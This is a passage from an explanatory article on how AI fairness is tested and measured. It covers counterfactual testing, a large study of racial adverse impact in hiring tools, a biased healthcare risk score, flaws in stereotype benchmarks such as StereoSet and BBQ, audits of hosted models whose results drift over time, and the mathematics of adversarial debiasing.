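Software engineers have developed another kind of search, which generates artificial cases instead of comparing group averages. A typical program creates a fictional loan applicant, changes only a protected attribute, and checks whether the decision changes. If it does, the program looks for more such cases among similar applicants. *Fairness Testing* (2017) is an early work on testing software for discrimination. A survey with the same main title by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected 100 papers on the subject.

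This approach needs no true outcomes and no large sample from each subgroup. It would quickly expose the gerrymandered model, because changing a Black man's recorded sex turns his approval into a refusal. But it would detect no bias if developers had deleted sex and race from the inputs, even if the model inferred both from proxies. Changing the proxies as well is difficult, because it requires knowing how an applicant's job, income and address would differ if they were of another race.

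The search also can't cover every input. A model with 20 inputs that each take ten values has $10^{20}$ possible combinations, and a computer checking a million per second would need about three million years to check them all. Many of those combinations describe people who don't exist, so the number of discriminatory cases a program finds isn't an estimate of how many real applicants the model harms.

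### Hiring tools that pass when pooled

The choice of groups changed the result of a study of real hiring tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that builds screening models for employers. They cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

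Pymetrics has job applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and employers are unlikely to consider the rest. It also tries to remove bias from each model before use.

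Researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the pooled data. The recommendation rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the four-fifths mark. The team then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact if a group failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

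| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 47 of 883 | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 82 of 772 | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 6 of 748 | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 4 of 877 | 0.8% |

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black applicants. (Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the study 26% is the share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the top group's rate in the affected positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

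Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps because they cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Bana told a trade journalist that this was "roughly the pattern we found" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). Grouping by occupation also hid most of the problem. Computer and mathematical jobs as a group narrowly passed, with an impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, but 8 of the 48 individual positions showed adverse impact.

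When groups were defined by both race and sex, about 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The corresponding figure was 35% for Black men and 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the benchmark, since each group then had to reach 80% of the rate for the most recommended combination of race and sex. The share of positions with adverse impact, unlike the share of applications, was slightly lower for Black women and Black men than for Black applicants overall.

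Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Some of the extra 54 are probably false alarms and others are probably real gaps that the correction hides, but the data aren't enough to tell which are which.

Bommasani and colleagues measured differences in recommendations but had no information on who would have done the jobs well, so they couldn't test equal opportunity or establish whether the differences were justified. The researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased, according to Stanford University (2026). The results come from one vendor's game-based tests, so they may not apply to tools that screen résumés.

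Some people rejected by all of these models may share no protected attribute. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each position's decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues note that such rejections won't always correspond to race, age or sex, so a test suite that lists only protected groups could miss them.

### Missing, coarse and disputed labels

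Even a tester with a good list of groups has to know who belongs to each. In the hiring data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race and 52% had no recorded gender. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants from a group had reported their race. Only 3,280 of the 6,984 possible comparisons (four racial groups across 1,746 positions) had enough people. The researchers therefore expect they undercounted the adverse impact.

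Missing labels shrink the sample and can also bias it, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. Suppose 40% of a group's repayers report their race, and the model approves 90% of them. The true positive rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on how many of the others the model approved. A tester can narrow this range only by assuming something about the people who didn't answer.

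Broad categories can hide gaps even when every label is present. For example, four-fifths of the repayers in an "Asian" category might belong to communities with a true positive rate of 92%, and the rest to communities with a rate of 72%. The category's average would be 88%, close enough to another group's 90% to pass most tests. Similarly, if a model treats people over 65 badly, an age band that starts at 50 may look normal.

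Finer categories would expose these gaps, but each split leaves fewer people per group, which is a known problem with small ethnic groups in hospital data. There is also no single correct set of categories to split. The hiring platform used US government racial categories, although many of its applicants lived outside the US. Bommasani and colleagues note that these options may not have matched how people describe themselves. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in housing and French people of Maghrebi descent in the job market, neither of whom would appear as a group in a US-style list of races.

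Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, argue that testers often treat Western demographic categories as universal and use the majority's results as the standard for everyone else. They want affected communities to help define the tests. That could add groups that outside testers would overlook, but communities may disagree about the categories, and some members may not want an organisation to record which groups they belong to.

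## Whether a bias score measures what it claims to measure

Even after a tester has agreed on a criterion and listed the groups, the score may not measure what the tester thinks it measures, and the result may not hold once people use the model. A carefully run test can have both problems, and collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal them.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Equalized odds compares a model's decisions with recorded outcomes, so it is only as reliable as the records. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients might each include 200 people who badly need extra care. A hospital might record that need for 180 of them in the first group but only 120 in the second, whose members see doctors less often. A model that reproduces these records perfectly satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Measured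 against real need, its true positive rates would be 90% and 60%.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a case like this in software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The software calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital system in the study automatically put forward patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

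The developer had trained the software to predict next year's medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. The score was close to calibrated for cost in both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among people with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, for reasons that may include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

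Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, so a retrained model would probably raise the share less. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions.

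There were reasons to choose cost as the label. The programme existed partly to save money, insurance data contain good cost records, and the Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used tools. A test that treated cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong.

Statistical methods can help compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used records from 1,024 patients to choose between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the label. Such a method can only choose among recorded outcomes. Even a count of chronic conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are.

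### How three benchmarks score a language model

Developers train a language model to predict words, and people then use it for many tasks, often with no true outcome to compare its answers with. Researchers instead write test items and check whether the model leans towards stereotypes. StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ are widely used collections of such items, known as benchmarks.

A StereoSet item offers three ways to fill a gap in a sentence. An invented example is "The accountant at our table was very ___", with the options "dull", "funny" and "purple". The first option fits a stereotype about accountants, the second contradicts it, and the third tests whether the model can follow the sentence. The stereotype score is the share of items on which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version than to the contradicting one. A score of 50% counts as unbiased, so a model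 can have a strong preference on every item and still count as unbiased if half of those preferences go each way.

CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention. For example, "My grandfather needed help with his new phone" might appear with "My nephew needed help with his new phone". To find out which sentence a model prefers, the tester hides one word at a time and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden word. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, write the total for a sentence $s$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ as

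$$\text{PLL}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid \text{all the other words in } s).$$

The model counts as biased if the stereotyped sentence has the higher total in more than half of the pairs. In this version the total includes the group word itself, so the first sentence may get a higher total partly because "grandfather" is a more common word than "nephew".

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has 58,492 items covering nine demographic categories and two combinations of them, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). An item in this style might read: "A man and a woman took the engineering exam, and one of them failed. Who failed?" The possible answers are the man, the woman and "unknown". This version is ambiguous, so only "unknown" is right. A clear version adds a fact that settles the question, for example that the man left half of the exam blank.

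For ambiguous items, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score as

$$100 \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (2r - 1),$$

where $r$ is the share of stereotyped answers among the answers that name a group. A score of zero means no lean in either direction. Very different models can get the same score, as these invented results for 1,000 ambiguous items show.

| | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
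| Answers "unknown" | 900 | 400 |
| Picks the stereotyped group | 80 | 330 |
| Picks the other group | 20 | 270 |
| Share of stereotyped picks, $r$ | 80% | 55% |
| Bias score | 6 | 6 |

The cautious model rarely guesses, but four out of five of its guesses match the stereotype. The guessing model guesses most of the time, but its guesses favour the stereotype only slightly. A developer would need to fix the two models differently, but couldn't tell that from the bias score alone.

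The formula drops the accuracy term for clear items. In the version given in *MASCRDM*, a model that answered "unknown" to every clear item would score −100, the most anti-stereotyped result possible, even though it never picked a group. Other studies use other formulas. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a difference between two published BBQ scores may therefore come from the calculation rather than the models.

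### Flawed items and conflicting scores

Crowdworkers wrote the items for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and other crowdworkers confirmed that each one reflected a stereotype. Many poor items still passed this check. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports its own later validation of samples from both benchmarks, in which people approved 80% of the CrowS-Pairs items and only 62% of the StereoSet items.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar checked the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs against an earlier inventory of 22 common pitfalls. One StereoSet item filed under gender compares a young grandfather with an old one, so it is about age. A CrowS-Pairs item compares women with house burglars as likely murderers, and it's unclear what a preference between those sentences would show about gender. Other pairs had their stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences swapped, so a biased answer is scored as unbiased.

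Software can introduce the same mistake. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, notes that in one widely used release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, so a programmer can easily read the labels backwards. Kumar deliberately added this error and a similar BBQ labelling error to a working audit. English scores fell to 0.49, which looks slightly anti-stereotyped, and every real difference between languages vanished, with nothing in the output to indicate an error.

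Benchmarks that measure gender bias well should rank models in roughly the same order, but they often don't. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar scored a range of older language models, including some that developers had debiased, on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.33 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none), too weak to distinguish from chance. Repairing the items raised it to 0.45, and balancing them so that both benchmarks covered the same kinds of stereotype raised it to 0.67. StereoSet mostly covers personality traits and CrowS-Pairs mostly covers behaviour, so each may have measured a different part of gender stereotyping. If so, it would be misleading to call either result a "gender bias score" without qualification.

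Tests that score the text a model writes in response to a prompt have the same problem. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) found average correlations between these metrics of 0.3 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias. They raised these to 0.90 and 0.98 by generating alternative prompts and keeping the combination on which the metrics agreed best. Selecting prompts this way makes the metrics consistent, but it can't show that their shared result is correct.

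More worryingly, stereotype scores can disagree with how well a model serves people. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) found that scores for gendered associations were largely unrelated to differences in how accurately models performed for men and women. RoBERTa-base, for example, was among the most biased models on one association score but had the smallest performance gap. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, had already found that many metrics were incompatible and depended heavily on the choice of sentence templates and words. They recommended testing fairness in the task for which people will use the model. These experiments used older and smaller models than today's, but any flaws in a benchmark's items or formulas remain when researchers apply it to newer models.

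### What else changes when a tester swaps a name

The fictional loan applicants described earlier are one form of paired test, and many audits of language models use another. The tester copies a prompt, changes only a name, pronoun or group word, and compares the model's answers. If the answers differ consistently, something about the swapped word caused the difference.

The words swapped in a bias test can signal more than the protected attribute being tested. A first name may suggest age, social class or religion as well as sex and ethnicity, and some names are much more common than others in training text. A test can also change more than one protected attribute at once. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates paired testing with the sentence "I am a Black woman and I love this song" and a copy about a white man. If a model rates the two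 sentences differently, the tester can't tell whether race, sex or the combination caused the difference.

Repeating a bias test with the same names doesn't make up for using too few of them. Suppose a tester uses three names for each of two groups and asks the model about each name 10,000 times. The results will show precisely how the model treats those six names, but three names are a small sample of a group's names. Counting every answer as a separate observation can therefore make a gap between the groups look certain when it would be unconvincing if the tester counted each name as one observation.

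As with the fictional applicants, a paired test misses bias that works through proxies it holds fixed. A real hiring tool may treat identical applications identically and still disadvantage one group by giving too much weight to an unbroken career.

Bias tests also fix the answer format, which can decide the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four audits of decision models. One found that swapping pronouns changed between 1% and 18% of verdicts in tests of two models, Jev and Laya. Another found no demographic effect in Jev across 150 scenarios and 1,012 BBQ items. It attributed this partly to a "don't know" option that absorbed many answers and partly to a preference for whichever option came first. A third found that removing the option to abstain turned abstentions into confident stereotyped picks. An audit that allows "don't know" may therefore be of little use to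 an employer whose software forces a choice.

### Changing the frame around a test item

*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept StereoSet's answer options and varied the situation around them. The prompts placed the model in one of 12 countries and one of five years from 1990 to 2030. They also presented the exchange as gossip, conversation or a direct statement, and described the observer as similar or dissimilar. This gives 12 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 360 versions of each item. Basu and Chakraborty tested six models on these versions of 50 items, and ran a smaller set of variations on all 4,229 StereoSet items.

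Presenting the exchange as gossip instead of a direct statement raised the share of stereotyped choices by three to seven percentage points in five of the six models. Setting it in 1990 instead of 2030 reliably raised the share in four of the six, by up to nine points. A dissimilar observer raised it by 13 points in DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 points in Grok 4.1, but barely changed it in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the larger run, all five open-weight models, which anyone can download, made more stereotyped choices in the 1990 setting, but gossip lowered the share in the Llama and Mistral models. So no simple correction would convert a score from one setting into a score for another.

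However, the prompts called for the option that "most people would consider typical". They may therefore test how well a model predicts people's stereotypes, and a model that predicts more stereotyping in 1990 than in 2030 may be right. Basu and Chakraborty accept this reading but argue that the instability still matters because applications built on a model would have it too.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a few practical decisions. In one, a model predicted whether a witness to a minor crime in Minneapolis would go to the police, to family or to a neighbour. For a witness called James Mitchell, Google's Gemini predicted the police 80% of the time when the scenario was set in 2019 and never when it was set in 2021. The police murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 is an obvious reason for some change. Basu and Chakraborty describe these tests as exploratory and don't treat them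 as an audit, but the size of the shift shows how much the year, which a tester might fill in without thinking, can affect the result.

### How much a score moves when nothing important changes

Testers need to know how much bias scores vary on their own before they can tell whether a difference between two scores is meaningful. Kumar measured this variation for comparisons between languages. Auditors often translate English test items into Hindi, for example, and interpret a lower average score as less bias in Hindi. Kumar tested ten open models in eight languages, using 362 English items from StereoSet, BBQ and a new collection, and their translations. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and higher scores mean a preference for the stereotype.

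Kumar also reworded the English items without changing their meaning, mostly by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording changed a model's average score by about 0.008. Translation lowered the average from 0.536 in English by between 0.007 (Spanish) and 0.030 (Hindi). The Spanish drop is no larger than the change from rewording, but the drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili clearly are. Poor translation explains little of these larger drops, since the drop beyond rewording was 0.018 among translations that fully preserved the stereotype, compared with 0.020 among all translations.

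Even the clear drops don't show that the models are fairer in those languages. Suppose a model scores 0.7 on one English item and 0.5 on another, and the translated items score 0.8 and 0.2. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which looks unbiased, although both preferences are now strong. Kumar found signs of this pattern. In most languages the scores were as far from 0.5 as in English, but on different items. An item's English score correlated with its translated score at only 0.23. In Hindi and Spanish, an item's score correlated at more than 0.8 with the score of a light rewording in the same language. The models therefore had fairly stable preferences in those two languages that differed from their English ones.

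Scores on the English items correlated at only 0.48 with scores on their reworded versions, which leaves most of the variation in the reworded scores unexplained. A single item's score therefore deserves little trust. Averages are more stable, but with about 360 items, Kumar's test would detect a true shift of 0.02 in one model only 19% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 850 items per language.

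Basu and Chakraborty instead found no significant difference between scores in English and scores in Hindi or Chinese when they asked four commercial models to answer translated StereoSet items. Their result may differ from Kumar's because they used different models, or because they recorded the models' choices while Kumar compared the probabilities of sentences. They also wrote new items directly in Swahili and Yoruba, and the models chose the stereotype in these close to 0% of the time. They attribute this to the models' poor grasp of those languages, which means a low bias score can come from a model that doesn't understand the question.

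### Why probes do better on artificial sentences

Another kind of test examines a model's representations, the lists of numbers it turns texts into, instead of its answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a text is about, for example, a man or a woman. Testers often report the probe's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random text about a woman a higher "woman" score than a random text about a man. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

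Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found AUCs of about 1.0 on artificial pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On more realistic text, the figure fell to between 0.55 and 0.75. Their explanation is that most realistic sentences don't mention a group at all. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts contains a marker such as "he" or "she", and the model represents the markers very distinctly, their formula for the best possible AUC reduces to

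$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

When three texts in ten contain a gender marker, the best possible AUC is 0.755. In 49% of comparisons neither text has a marker, so the probe can only guess, and it gets about half of those wrong. When only one text in ten contains a marker, the best possible AUC falls to about 0.6, even though the model is the same and represents gender just as distinctly.

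Hai and Li tested the full formula on six open models and four kinds of bias. They could predict how the AUC would fall as markers became rarer from a single measurement on the artificial pairs. The theory assumes that unmarked text carries no information about the group. This isn't quite true if a text mentions a stereotyped occupation, so they measured that effect separately.

A weak probe result may come from a shortage of markers or a small sample. With 50 unmarked texts from each group, chance alone gives the AUC a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a result of 0.55 is almost no evidence about the model. Hai and Li recommend reporting such a test as underpowered, not as a finding that the model is unbiased. A perfect result on artificial pairs is also weak evidence of unfairness. It mainly shows that the model can distinguish "he" from "she", which it must do to write a correct sentence.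 A probe alone can't establish whether the model uses that information to treat anyone differently.

### When an audit expires

A valid result can also go out of date, because organisations often use language models hosted by a provider, which may change or withdraw them at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated one audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. Models decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Within each comparison, the business pitch stayed the same and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed.

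Each run covered 216 founder profiles, which combined 36 names, two levels of university prestige and three countries of study, and repeated each profile 25 times. Facchini's main measure was the extra money that founders from elite universities received. Education isn't a protected attribute, and investors might have good reasons to consider it. Facchini chose it because the effect was large and appeared in every model, making changes over time easier to detect.

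OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models in the first audit still available under the same name a year later. It received byte-for-byte identical prompts, yet the pattern of nine measured effects had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The table gives some of these effects in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| GPT-4.1's preference for | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
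|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French over white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one row. The French advantage disappeared, and the change is clearly significant if each request counts as a separate observation. But there were only six French names, and no single effect passed the stricter test, which treats each name as one observation and corrects for the number of comparisons. The preference for women didn't detectably change, so an auditor who measured only sex might have concluded that the old result still held.

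Facchini couldn't identify what had changed. OpenAI may have replaced the model or run it differently. The records from 2025 also don't confirm which model answered, so the only evidence of its identity is the code that sent the requests.

Replacement models differed more clearly from their predecessors. DeepSeek's older model had favoured elite founders mainly by giving them about €30,000 more once it decided to invest. In its successor, that gap fell to about €9,000, but the gap in the chance of getting any investment grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. The successor's preference for women was also larger, at 0.54 standard deviations compared with 0.19.

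Some results did last. Every model favoured elite founders in every run, and every model favoured women. It is therefore reasonable to expect the next model of this kind to show some preference for elite universities, but not a preference of a particular size. A pass mark depends on that size, so a model change could alter whether a tool passes. This is a problem for rules with a fixed timetable, such as New York City's, which accept an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Some providers promised no notice of model changes, and others promised up to six months. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and recording the exact version behind every answer, since otherwise an organisation may not know that its audit no longer applies.

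### What a narrow test can establish

A test can be useless as a measure of "bias" in general and still support a narrower claim. If a model repeatedly refuses a harmless request about people from one region but fulfills the same request about people from another, a paired test has found unequal treatment. That finding holds even if the model does well on StereoSet and the test doesn't cover hiring or lending.

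People who evaluate models at work seem to want this kind of precision. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 of them in the summer of 2024. All 12 had rejected public tests that weren't specific enough to their systems, and no more than two of them used any one of the public tests they discussed. Half were uneasy about using public test data because a developer may have trained the model on it. One interviewee said that after running a test "you end up with a number", with no way to tell when that number becomes a problem. The interviews can't show how common these views are, but the complaints match the flaws researchers have found.

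In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) present a test of how models treat social, religious and regional groups in Iraq. They claim only that it measures whether a model treats matched prompts alike. For example, it might check whether a model answers the same ordinary request about two communities. It also uses questions like BBQ's. In one illustration, a student from Karbala and another from Dhi Qar apply for a scholarship, one file is late, and the model must say whose. A matching version adds that the student from Dhi Qar submitted on time.

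Alseelawi and Aljumaily published their hypotheses, measures and rules for excluding data before running any model, a practice called pre-registration. This matters because bias metrics often disagree, so a tester who tries several can usually find a reassuring result to report. Their refusal test will use 50 pairs of requests, and they assume that a model will refuse exactly one request in about 15 of those pairs. They calculated in advance that the test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if about 84% of those refusals fell on the same side. A model that refused one side twice as often as the other could easily pass, so a pass would rule out only a very lopsided pattern. They also report the model's response rate with every result, so that a model can't look fair by refusing everyone.

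The test has not yet been run on any model. In the first review of its draft items, 24 of 25 sets of items failed at least one check. Some swaps broke the grammar of the Arabic sentence, which would have changed more than the group named. The designers made these mistakes even though they knew the earlier benchmarks' flaws and had written checklists to avoid them. They found the faults while they were still easy to fix.

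The narrow claim also limits what Qistas can detect. Alseelawi and Aljumaily left out questions about sectarian stereotypes, because writing them would have meant treating a sectarian stereotype as the expected error, and no neutral source could settle the right answer. They acknowledge that a reviewer may think these questions would have produced the most revealing findings. A model could treat both members of every matched pair in Qistas alike and still repeat sectarian stereotypes to its users.

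## How adversarial debiasing trains a model

A bias test checks a finished model, whereas adversarial debiasing builds a fairness criterion into training by setting the predictor against an adversary that tries to predict the protected attribute. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) lists versions of the method in two well-known fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. The version Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 is a good starting point because its adversary receives only the predictor's output.

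### Two models and two losses

The predictor computes a score for each person, such as the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Its loss, $L_P$, measures how badly the scores match the true outcomes. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the actual outcome. If an applicant repays, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

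The adversary takes the predictor's score and computes the probability that the person belongs to each group. Its loss, $L_A$, measures how badly these probabilities match the person's recorded group. Training uses scores rather than yes-or-no decisions because it makes tiny changes to a model's weights (its adjustable numbers). A tiny change shifts the scores slightly but leaves nearly all decisions the same, so the decisions wouldn't show which changes help.

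Each training step uses a small batch of past cases for which the developer knows both the outcome and the group:

1. The predictor scores the cases.
2. The adversary estimates each person's group from the score.
3. The training procedure changes the adversary's weights to lower $L_A$.
4. It changes the predictor's weights to lower $L_P$ while raising $L_A$.

When training ends, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor.

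### What the adversary receives

The adversary's inputs depend on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, it receives only the score. The loan model from the earlier example approves 62% of group A and 48% of group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. An adversary given only the decisions could guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, which would be correct for 1,140 of the 2,000 applicants, or 57%. If the approval rates were equal, it could do no better than 50%.

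For equalized odds, the adversary receives the true outcome as well as the score. The outcome alone gives some information about the group, since 60% of the people who would repay are in group A. The adversary has that information whatever the predictor does, so only what the score adds to it matters. In the loan example, the model's decisions add nothing. Group A makes up 60% of both the approved repayers (540 of 900) and the refused ones (60 of 100), and 40% of defaulters whether or not the model approves them. The decisions would therefore help an adversary for demographic parity predict the group, but not one for equalized odds.

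For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with the outcome in question, such as those who would repay.

### How the predictor's weights change

A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast a loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues replace the predictor's usual gradient with

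$$g_P - \operatorname{proj}_{g_A}(g_P) - \alpha\, g_A,$$

where $g_P$ and $g_A$ are the gradients of $L_P$ and $L_A$ with respect to the predictor's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adversary's influence. The middle term is a projection, meaning the part of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient.

Suppose the predictor has only two weights. The gradient of its own loss is (3, 1), and the gradient of the adversary's loss is (1, 0). Lowering the first weight would reduce both losses. The table shows what happens with $\alpha = 1$. Each figure is a first approximation and must be multiplied by the step size.

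| Terms in the update | Change in weights | Change in $L_P$ | Change in $L_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's gradient only | (−3, −1) | −10 | −3 |
| Without the projection | (−2, −1) | −7 | −2 |
| Without the $\alpha$ term | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| All three | (1, −1) | +2 | +1 |

Without the projection, the step lowers the adversary's loss, because the predictor's own gradient outweighs the $\alpha$ term. The projection removes the part of the step that would lower that loss. Without the $\alpha$ term, the predictor never makes the adversary's task harder, and would probably make it easier over time because gradients from random batches are noisy.

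In this example, the full update raises both the adversary's loss and the predictor's. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the predictor's loss would fall by 0.4 and the adversary's would rise by 0.2. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects how much accuracy the predictor may lose.

### A simulated example

The simulation described at the start has a solution simple enough to check by hand. Write $r$ for the group label, 0 or 1, and $u$ for the noisy measurement. Zhang and colleagues first trained an ordinary model, which learned roughly

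$$\text{score} = \sigma(0.7u + 0.7r),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then added an adversary for demographic parity, and the model became

$$\text{score} = \sigma(0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6) = \sigma\big(0.6(u - r) + 0.6\big).$$

The measurement $u$ averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. Subtracting $r$ shifts group 1 down by one unit, so $u - r$ has the same distribution in both groups. The score depends only on $u - r$, so it's independent of group, and approval rates match at any threshold.

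| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 50% | 76% |
| Ordinary model: average score | 50% | 76% |
| Ordinary model: scores above 0.5 | 50% | 92% |
| Debiased model: average score | 63% | 63% |
| Debiased model: scores above 0.5 | 76% | 76% |

The debiased model gives both groups an average score equal to the base rate of the whole population. Its scores are therefore too high for group 0 and too low for group 1, which again shows the conflict between demographic parity and calibration.

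The model makes its score independent of group by using the group label, $r$. Two people with the same measurement, $u = 1$, get a score of 0.77 in group 0 and 0.65 in group 1. The ordinary model gave them 0.67 and 0.80. In effect, the debiased model compares each person with their own group's average. If the developer had deleted $r$, a model of this form could have made its score independent of group only by ignoring $u$ too, which would have given everyone the same score. Zhang and colleagues say the predictor usually gets the protected attribute as an input, though the method doesn't require it. A lender with no record of an applicant's group couldn't use this model.

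### What the guarantees require

When the score contains no information about the group, the best the adversary can do is predict each group's share of the population. For two equally large groups, its average cross-entropy is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Zhang and colleagues proved a converse. If the adversary predicts the group as well as the score allows and its loss is still no lower than this benchmark, then the score is independent of the group, and the predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof for equalized odds is the same, except that the benchmark is the lowest loss the adversary could reach from the true outcome alone.

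These results hold for any kind of model, but they don't show that training will produce an adversary this good or a predictor that defeats it. A separate result is that if both models converge during training, meaning that their weights settle down, the adversary gains no advantage from the predictor's output. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Convex means bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill leads to the lowest point, and concave means the same shape upside down. Neural networks rarely have losses like this, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue that such proofs need an assumption of this kind. They also assume convergence rather than prove it, and note that it is hard to guarantee in practice.

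Defeating a weak adversary guarantees less. If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, for example, defeating it shows only that the score has no linear relationship with the protected attribute.

The theorems also apply to an adversary that is completely defeated, and approval rates can still differ widely when the adversary is only nearly defeated. An adversary that predicts group as well as possible from the loan model's decisions has a loss of 0.683. That is only 1.4% below 0.693, yet the approval rates differ by 14 percentage points. A developer who watched only the adversary's loss could think the model had almost reached demographic parity.

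### Early results on census data and word analogies

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers have used for years. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was sex. The predictor and adversary were small logistic models. The aim was equalized odds, so the adversary received the true income bracket. They trained the predictor once with the adversary and once without.

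Accuracy on the test data fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The error rates come from the paper, and the last two rows are calculated from its published counts.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |
| Predicted to be high earners | 8% | 12% | 25% | 22% |

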